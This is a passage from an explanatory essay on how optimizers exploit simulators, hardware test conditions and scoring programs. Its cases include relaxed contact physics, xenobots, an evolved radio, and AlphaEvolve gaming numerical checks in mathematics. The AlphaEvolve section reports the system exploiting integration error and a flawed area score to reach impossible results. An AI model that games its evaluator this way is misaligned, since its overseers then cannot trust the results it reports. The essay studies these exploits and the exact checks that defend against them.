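- **No signal.** The optimizer tries candidates that lead towards the good design, but a strict simulator gives them all the same poor score, so selection has nothing to work with.
- **An overcautious guard.** The optimizer finds the design, but a rule meant to block exploits or save time rejects it.

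Making a simulator more accurate can narrow the optimizer's search or remove the signal that a less accurate simulator would provide. A guard is a separate rule that a team can add to a simulator of any accuracy.

### Why strict contact can hide a good movement

If a simulated hand is scored by how far it pushes a cup, every movement that misses the cup scores zero, whether it misses by a centimetre or a metre. An optimizer that improves its candidates in small steps therefore has no way to detect that it is getting closer. A programmer could reward closeness to the cup, but for a harder task, such as climbing a wall, they would need to know in advance which hand should go where, and when.

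A relaxed simulator can instead let the hand push from a distance. If the force starts when the gap is 5 centimetres and grows steadily as the gap closes, a hand 2 centimetres away pushes three times as hard as one 4 centimetres away, so each small move closer pushes the cup further. Sims's twitching swimmers probably developed their exploit through the same kind of gradual reward, but in a relaxed simulator the programmer adds the false force on purpose and removes it later.

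Mordatch, Todorov and Popović (2012), in *Discovery of Complex Behaviors through Contact-Invariant Optimization*, used this idea to animate human figures. Their method divides a movement into 10 to 20 phases of half a second each. In every phase, each hand and foot has a number c, which sets how strongly the program treats it as touching something. The optimizer chooses c along with the movement, and c affects two costs:

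- The contact cost is c·(|e|² + |ė|²), where e measures the gap and misalignment between the hand or foot and the nearest surface, and ė measures how fast e is changing, which includes slipping.
- The force cost for a foot is 0.01/(c² + 0.001) for each unit of squared force. Raising c from 0 to 1 makes force about 1,000 times cheaper.

A foot in mid-air can therefore hold up the body, but only if c is high, and the contact cost then penalizes the gap beneath the foot. The best way to keep the force and avoid the penalty is to put the foot on the ground. Some earlier methods supported the torso directly with an invisible force. Mordatch and colleagues argue that their method is easier to tighten because every false force already acts where real contact could occur.

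Another cost penalizes any motion that the available forces can't explain. The optimizer introduces these costs in three stages:

1. Only the goal counts, so the figure may reach it in a physically impossible way.
2. The contact cost applies, and the physics cost applies at a tenth of its full weight. The program may also add hints about balance.
3. The physics cost applies at full weight, and the hints are removed.

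Starting from a motionless pose, the method found ways to stand up, climb over obstacles and do handstands. When one figure had to reach a target that was too high, it climbed onto another figure. Each animation took 2 to 10 minutes to compute on a four-core computer. Mordatch and colleagues say that tightening the physics gradually was often important, but they give no success rates with and without it.

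Even the last stage was far from realistic. The program put all of a figure's mass in its torso, which in effect gave the limbs unlimited strength. The figures sometimes stood with bent knees or held their arms out, since neither took any effort. If the programmer allowed too few phases, a figure could make physically impossible leaps. The experiments produced only animations and included no robot trials, so they show that relaxed physics can help an optimizer invent movements, but not that those movements would work on a machine.

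### Results with and without the relaxed stage

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Parameterized Quasi-Physical Simulators for Dexterous Manipulations Transfer*, did measure the difference. They wanted a simulated robot hand to reproduce 51 recorded human movements, such as picking up a spoon and waving it back and forth. Their system, QuasiSim, begins with loose physics and tightens it:

1. It represents the hand as a cloud of points that can move partly on their own, and it uses very soft contact forces that act at a distance.
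2. It makes the hand rigid again, then stiffens the contact forces in eight steps.
3. It trains neural networks to correct the remaining differences from a standard simulator, either Bullet or Isaac Gym, while it continues to refine the movement.

The table shows how many movements succeeded in Bullet under three limits on tracking error. These counts were calculated from the published percentages. DGrasp-Tracking is a reinforcement-learning method that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison.

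| Method | Strictest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuasiSim, all stages | 14 | 19 | 30 |
| QuasiSim, some relaxed stages removed | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| QuasiSim, starting with strict physics | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| DGrasp-Tracking, with relaxed stages | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| DGrasp-Tracking, without them | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The relaxed stages doubled QuasiSim's successes at the loosest limit and accounted for all of them at the strictest. Some of the gain may come from extra optimization, since the relaxed stages give the program more chances to improve a movement. But removing only some of the stages gave intermediate results, and the stages also helped a very different method, so the relaxation itself probably mattered.

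Soft contact was less reliable when nothing tightened it later. Liu and colleagues also tested a planner that used their tightest hand-written physics, with and without softened contact. At the loosest limit, softening raised its successes from 16 to 19 in Bullet but lowered them from 16 to 12 in Isaac Gym. Accuracy at the end also mattered, since leaving out the neural networks that correct QuasiSim's physics reduced its successes in Bullet from 30 to 21 at the loosest limit and from 14 to 3 at the strictest.

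The relaxed stages helped the optimizer find movements that Bullet itself scored as successes. These movements were hard for the search to reach, so a team can recover movements missed this way by changing the search path while keeping a strict simulator for the final score.

The experiment is still an indirect test of discovery. A human recording supplied each movement, so the optimizer had to work out how to perform it with a robot hand but didn't have to invent anything unexpected. The main tests also ran in Bullet and Isaac Gym instead of on a physical robot, and both simulators have contact errors of their own.

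### Moving without feet

In a standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward quickly, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. The cutoff saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall over and thrash on the floor for the rest of the trial. The thrashing would lower its total reward, and the learning algorithm could wrongly attribute the lower reward to the good steps earlier in the trial.

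Dharna and colleagues describe what happened when Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff. Batra and colleagues' algorithm, introduced in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), collects many different gaits, which they classify by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. They assumed that values near zero for both feet would be impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground.

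A six-legged robot had already produced a similar surprise. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a large collection of gaits for the robot to try if it was damaged. They divided the share of time each foot spends on the ground into five levels, giving 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, and searched for the fastest gait in each. Lehman and colleagues report that the team expected to find no gait for the combination in which no foot touches the ground. The evolutionary search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

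Neither account reports testing these footless gaits on hardware, so we can't tell whether they are discoveries or exploits. Both gaits are plausible in principle, since people can shuffle along on their hips. But the humanoid's speed may depend on how the simulator handles friction under its hips, and the real six-legged robot carries a computer and a depth camera that could get in the way when it is upside down.

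These cases show that a guard can hide a whole class of behaviour. However, the height cutoff would end the humanoid's trial in a perfect simulator too, so accuracy does not cause this. Better physics can make a guard unnecessary. With a good model of belly contact, for example, Jakobi could have dropped the penalty for his eight-legged robot dragging its belly and used evolution to test whether dragging was ever useful.

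Lehman and colleagues describe another case that shows how hard it is to write a guard that rejects only exploits. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push a small box around. The search found ways to hit the box that forced the fingers open and left them holding it firmly. A rule that discarded any trial in which a disabled joint moved would have rejected this, which would be correct only if the real fingers would stay shut when hit the same way. A better model of the gripper could help determine whether they would, whereas the rule would discard the trial in either case.

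### From the simulator to the damaged robot

Although Cully's team may never have tried the flipped gait on a real robot, they tried many others from the same search. Each search simulated 40 million candidates, took about two weeks on one computer and produced around 13,000 gaits. The robot then used the simulated speeds as predictions and corrected them through trials:

1. It tries the gait with the best combination of predicted speed and uncertainty.
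2. It measures the real speed and changes the predictions for that gait and similar ones.
3. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

Suppose the fastest gait in simulation reaches 0.40 metres per second there but only 0.10 on the real robot. The robot then lowers its predictions for similar gaits and tries a different kind, with a predicted speed of 0.35. If that one reaches 0.33 and no remaining prediction is above 0.35, the robot stops. An exploit can therefore waste a trial or two, but the robot doesn't need a rule to exclude it beforehand.

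The undamaged robot reached a median speed of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. With one leg missing, it reached 0.21 and the standard gait reached 0.04. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.17 and 0.05. Across the four types of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a new gait.

These gaits were useful, worked on hardware, and came from a simulator fast enough for a very wide search. With a simulator 100 times slower, two weeks would have allowed 400,000 candidates, or about 26 for each of the 15,625 combinations instead of 2,560. The collection would almost certainly have been worse. But the damaged robot needed only one gait that worked, and Cully and colleagues did not report running the slower search, so we can't say whether the robot would have failed to find one.

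### Organisms built from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used a simple simulator to evolve bodies made of small cubes, some passive and some contracting like muscle. They then built the bodies from skin and heart cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The living versions became known as xenobots.

The first designs did not transfer to real organisms. The team had simulated them on land and let evolution precisely tune the timing of their contractions. The winners bounded, and were entirely off the ground for an average of 47% of each cycle. The real organisms sank in water and always kept part of their underside on the dish, and the team's building method could not reproduce such gaits. The bounding designs were exploits because their high scores depended on conditions that the real organisms never met.

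The team then made the contractions in the simulator happen at random times and ran evolution 100 times from different starting populations. They put the best design from each run through two filters:

- A robustness filter removed designs that could not keep moving well when the timing of their contractions varied.
- A build filter removed designs with small gaps, which living cells tend to close, and designs with too little passive tissue to make room for future organs or cargo.

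The paper fully compares simulated and living organisms for one design, the most robust that was also stable and energy-efficient. The team built six organisms from it and recorded 27 ten-minute trials. The organisms moved in the predicted direction. When the team turned them upside down, they covered significantly less distance, as the simulator had predicted. Turning them over is a useful control because a lump of beating heart tissue might drift whatever its shape.

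One of the 100 winners reached this test, and it worked, but the team picked it for its robustness rather than at random, so the result doesn't give a survival rate. The team also built a design with a hole through its middle, but without muscle, so it could not test how the design moved. Carrying an object in a pouch worked only in simulation. But pairs of organisms in the dish sometimes collided, stuck together and circled each other, as the simulator had predicted.

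Kriegman and colleagues narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by changing the organisms. Their simulator did not include cilia, the tiny beating hairs that can move such tissue through water, so they blocked the growth of cilia for these tests. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed a real source of movement that was unavailable to evolution in the simulator.

The robustness filter may also have rejected good designs. The simulator gave the heart cells random timing, but the real cells coordinated their beats on their own, which made the organisms move better. A design that depended on coordinated beats would probably have failed the filter, yet it might have worked in the dish. If so, a more accurate model of the cells would have kept a working design from being rejected.

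### Has accuracy ever discarded a discovery?

To confirm that a cheap simulator revealed something an accurate one would miss, we would need a behaviour that an optimizer found in the cheap simulator, that worked in reality, and that an otherwise similar search at higher fidelity missed. None of the cases above meets all three conditions.

| Behaviour found in simulation | Tried in reality? | Comparison with a stricter search |
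|---|---|---|
| Animated climbs and handstands | No | No success rates given |
| Robot hand copying human movements | Not in the main tests | Half as many successes at the loosest limit |
| Humanoid moving on its hips | No trial reported | None reported |
| Six-legged robot walking on its back | No trial reported | None reported |
| The same robot's other gaits | Yes | None reported |
| Organisms built from frog cells | Yes | None reported |

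Lehman and colleagues also describe a simpler success. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He evolved several, using basic tests such as whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. Somebody built one, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. The basic tests were good enough, but the same table would presumably have passed a detailed structural simulation too.

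The navigation experiments by Truong and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. Networks trained with simplified motion did better on a real Spot robot than networks trained with full dynamics. But the amount of training differed too, and the full-dynamics simulator, though more detailed, was apparently less accurate in the respect that mattered. The successful networks also learned to reach a given point, which is not an unexpected behaviour.

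It is therefore plausible but unproven that accurate simulators miss discoveries that less accurate ones would reveal. Liu and colleagues give good evidence that a strict contact model can keep an optimizer from reaching solutions that the same simulator would accept. The argument that accuracy narrows the search rests mostly on arithmetic, and the footless gaits are evidence about a cutoff and an untested design, not the accuracy of the physics.

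Cully's six-legged robot would be well suited to testing why an accurate simulator might miss working gaits. A team could build one collection of gaits in a fast simulator and two in an accurate one, matching the number of candidates in one case and the computing time in the other. If the accurate simulator missed working gaits even with the same number of candidates, the missing signal would be the likely cause. If it missed them only with the same computing time, the cause would be the narrower search. Each trial on the real robot takes about eight seconds, so testing 100 gaits from each collection would require only about 40 minutes of walking.

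## Do exploits end when evaluation is real or exact?

Some evaluations contain no simulator error. Engineers can score every candidate on real hardware, and mathematicians can set an optimizer problems whose answers a computer can check exactly. Optimizers have still earned high scores in both settings without achieving what people wanted. On hardware, they exploited the measurements and the narrow test conditions. In mathematics, they usually exploited an approximate check, and sometimes the question itself.

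### An oscillator that was really a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal. Conventional designs set the frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Paul Layzell therefore tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment.

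Tests on real hardware can be fast. Layzell plugged ten transistors into a board of computer-controlled switches that could connect them in any combination. For each candidate circuit, the computer set the switches in under a millisecond, waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and measured the output for 2 milliseconds. At about 8 milliseconds per trial, a million trials would take a little over two hours.

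The score had three parts: the signal's amplitude a, how close its average frequency f came to the target of 25 kilohertz, and how steady the frequency was. They combined roughly as

score = a + k·(f_min/f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured and k is a constant. Signals at or below 60 hertz earned only the amplitude points. Layzell chose that cutoff so that hum from the mains supply, which is 50 hertz in Britain, could not pass as oscillation. He rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate and evolution otherwise had nothing to build on.

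Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The aerial was the circuit board's metal tracks, which were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

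The radio signals passed because they were stable enough over the 2-millisecond measurement, which consisted of 20 readings. A signal that swept from 20 to 30 kilohertz in one second would change by only 20 hertz in 2 milliseconds. If it were measured near 25 kilohertz, it would get almost full marks for both frequency and steadiness. Several measurements spread over a second would have detected the sweep.

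The reward for amplitude also let the radio evolve gradually, since a circuit that amplified noise scored higher than a silent one. Layzell had blocked the mains hum, an outside signal, in advance, but the evolved circuit picked up a different one.

The radio waves and the circuit's response to them were real, so this was not a simulator exploit. More accurate physics would not have prevented it, just as it would not fix a badly chosen objective. But the circuit would lose its high score in a room without computers, because the laboratory bench where it was tested did not represent all the places where someone might use it.

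### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

Layzell found several other hidden dependencies, some of them in earlier experiments.

| What some circuits depended on | What happened when it changed |
|---|---|
| The oscilloscope used to measure them, which gave current a path to ground | The circuit stopped working when someone unplugged it |
| The power supply staying undisturbed | Oscillation stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench |
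| The order in which the computer set the switches | The circuit did not start oscillating |
| The individual transistors | Swapping them for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30% |

Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, using a small corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Engineers would normally use a counter, a timer or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson's circuit had none of these. Bird and Layzell report that it relied on feedback loops and a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which changed the internal delays according to the input frequency. According to a popular account, five of its 37 logic gates had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed when they lost power.

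Designers normally treat such a chip as a set of logic gates and ignore its analogue quirks. Those quirks vary slightly between chips of the same model, and testing on a single chip doesn't reward a circuit for working on others. Thompson's circuit performed its task on the chip he tested, so it would be a failure only for someone who wanted to manufacture it.

A team could test each circuit on five boards in different rooms and count only its lowest score. This is domain randomization with real hardware, and it would take five times as many trials. It would also reject some designs that exploit useful but unusual physics. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining evolution makes circuits easier to understand but loses the possible advantages of unconventional design.

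They regard the radio as a discovery and call it only the second device known to have constructed its own sensor in a way that resembles natural evolution. A simulation could hardly have produced it, because programmers model only the signals they expect to matter, and few would include radio waves from the computer on the next desk. Even the successful oscillators did not oscillate in Layzell's simulation, although it included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits. This is good evidence that a design that works can fail in a fairly detailed simulator, although he did not run a separate evolutionary search in it.

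### Cheating at mathematics

In mathematics, a set of numbers has the same properties regardless of the room or components, but scoring programs often approximate those properties to save time.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. A language model rewrites programs, a scoring program evaluates the results, and the system builds new programs from the better ones. For most problems, each program was a search method that could try millions of constructions in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so the search was likely to find even a very rare fault in the scoring.

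Researchers using AlphaEvolve observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One problem asked for a function f with the highest possible score, where the score is the smallest value of the integral of f(x)·f(x+t) for any shift t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under f. Earlier proofs put the best possible score between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

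Such errors are easy to create. If a program estimates the area under a function from its height at 100 points, a function with a narrow spike at each point appears to have a large area when its true area is very small. The proven limit made the impossible scores easy to recognize, but it would not have helped anyone detect a false score of 0.39.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, which worked well on related problems. The integral then becomes a finite sum that changes linearly with t between consecutive multiples of the step width. Its minimum must therefore be at one of a finite number of shifts, which the program can check one by one. This removes the gap between sampled points and leaves only rounding error.

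Another exploit would have worked even with perfect arithmetic. AlphaEvolve had to find networks with as few triangles as possible for each density of connections. It proposed 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a graph of triangle density against connection density. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

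The true minimum curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line joining those points passes below it. For example, the lowest possible triangle density is 0 at a connection density of 1/2 and 2/9 at 2/3. Halfway between them, the straight line gives about 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the correct answer.

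Calculating the area under those lines to more digits would not have helped, because the lines were in the wrong place. The team instead used a proven limit on how fast the minimum can rise. From each point, the new program drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. Neither line can pass below the true curve. AlphaEvolve could then improve its score only by finding better networks, and it converged to the correct solution.

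Georgiev and colleagues blocked a third possible exploit in advance. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides one number by another, and both approach zero as the lines become parallel, so rounding errors can dominate the result. The team required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units. Like a minimum size for evolved robots, this restricts the candidates instead of correcting the calculation, and it would also reject a valid arrangement with contacts outside the cube.

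### How interval arithmetic closes the gaps

A scoring program may need to confirm that a function is never negative. Suppose it checks p(x) = (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every value it checks is zero or positive, so p passes, although p(0.15) is −0.0025.

Checking every 0.01 would catch this function, but an optimizer could switch to (x − 0.10)(x − 0.11), which is negative only between two neighbouring grid points. The new dip is a hundredth as deep, though multiplying the function by 100 restores the depth unless the program limits how large its values can be. The finer grid has moved the exploit, much as a smaller time step can lead an optimizer to faster motions.

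Interval arithmetic checks whole ranges instead of separate points. It represents each quantity by a lower and an upper limit, and calculates limits that must contain every possible result:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- The computer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding cannot push the true value outside the range.

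For x between 0.14 and 0.16, x − 0.1 lies in [0.04, 0.06] and x − 0.2 lies in [−0.06, −0.04]. Their product lies in [−0.0036, −0.0016]. This proves p is negative throughout that range, so the program can reject it.

The method can also prove that a function is acceptable. For q(x) = p(x) + 0.01, three ranges are enough to cover every x between 0 and 1. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the two factors of p lie in [0, 0.1] and [−0.1, 0], so their product lies in [−0.01, 0] and q lies in [0, 0.01]. Below 0.1 and above 0.2, the factors never have opposite signs, so p is at least zero and q is positive.

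Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide. If q were p(x) + 0.005, the same calculation would give [−0.005, 0.005], which doesn't rule out negative values, although this q is never below 0.0025. Splitting the range at 0.15 rules them out, because the lower limit then becomes zero in both halves. Harder problems may need many such splits, which can make the check slow.

### What exact checks changed

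Georgiev and colleagues used rational arithmetic instead of interval arithmetic in some scoring programs. Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions of whole numbers. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and gives 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3. For one problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast floating-point check, which they call "leaky", with a slower and more reliable rational one. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and rational arithmetic. They don't report how many false solutions the fast check accepted, so we can't tell how much the rational check helped.

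*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses deterministic programs to check proposed solutions to hard problems. A deterministic program gives the same answer every time, but that answer is not necessarily exact, because a program that rounds badly can repeat the same mistake.

A numerical solution with a small enough error can sometimes be used to prove that an exact solution exists. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Floating-point arithmetic left tiny overlaps, but once these totaled less than about 10⁻²⁰, the team could use simple mathematical results to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, the team accepted errors below 10⁻⁸. Those solutions are very good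 candidates but remain unproven, and the team suggests certifying them in future work with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic.

An exact check also stays reliable under repeated use, unlike a second simulator. If the check is correct, it rejects every false candidate, even after a million attempts. A team could therefore search with a fast but exploitable program and check the best results exactly, although exploits might still displace good solutions from the shortlist.

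Some claims cover infinitely many cases, so calculating examples can't prove them. In a kind of finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found a formula for sets of points that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system wrote a proof of the sets' size, and a third translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This worked in three dimensions, but the proofs in four dimensions were too difficult to translate, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

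### The claim may not be the one people wanted

An exact check guarantees only the claim as stated. For example, someone could prove in Lean that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, even if the program always returns an empty list. The claim omits the requirement that the output contain the original items, and better arithmetic cannot reveal that omission.

In a less obvious case, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N whole numbers with few different sums and few different products modulo a prime. Mathematicians want to know how fast the larger of those two counts must grow as N increases without limit. The best general construction gives roughly N^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better.

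A computer can count sums and products exactly, so the improvement was real for those sets. But Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it came from features of relatively small sets that become negligible as N grows. Because the score measured a finite case and the question was about a limit, someone who looked only at the verified numbers could have wrongly announced progress.

Unexpected results can also reveal a mistake by the people who set the problem. In a question about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied an inequality, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. AlphaEvolve's results suggested that more pairs worked. The team then realized they had overlooked the consequences of one of their conditions, that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities they proposed. Dharna and colleagues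 write that machine learning often gives people what they asked for but not what they wanted, though here the team's request was right and their expectation was wrong.

### Why physics has no equivalent certificate

A mathematical object is completely defined by its description, so a computer can check everything relevant to a claim about it. A robot's description leaves out an unknown number of physical details, such as the wear on its joints or the dust on the floor.

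Interval arithmetic can prove that a simulator has solved its equations correctly, but not that its assumptions hold in reality. Suppose a block slides across a floor with a starting speed v between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second and a friction coefficient μ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it must stop after 0.30 to 0.57 metres. If part of the floor is wet and μ is really 0.1, the block slides about 2 metres. The calculation was correct, but the friction was outside the assumed range. Similarly, exact arithmetic would have prevented the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator, but it would not have prevented an error caused by a wrong value for the cable's strength.

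Even the mathematical part becomes difficult when motion is unstable. If small differences double every tenth of a second, as they might in a rapid series of collisions, an uncertainty of one micrometre grows to about a metre in two seconds. The guaranteed range may then be too wide to be useful.

Checking that a simulated robot obeys a physical law, such as conservation of energy, can only partly replace testing in the real world, because a robot can pass that check and still rely on friction that no real floor provides.

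Real trials provide evidence about what the equations leave out, but only for the conditions tested. Jakobi's corridor robot succeeded in all 60 real trials. If the trials were independent, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in mazes like his was below about 5%. More successes in the same maze would lower that limit, but they would not show how the robot would do on a wet floor.
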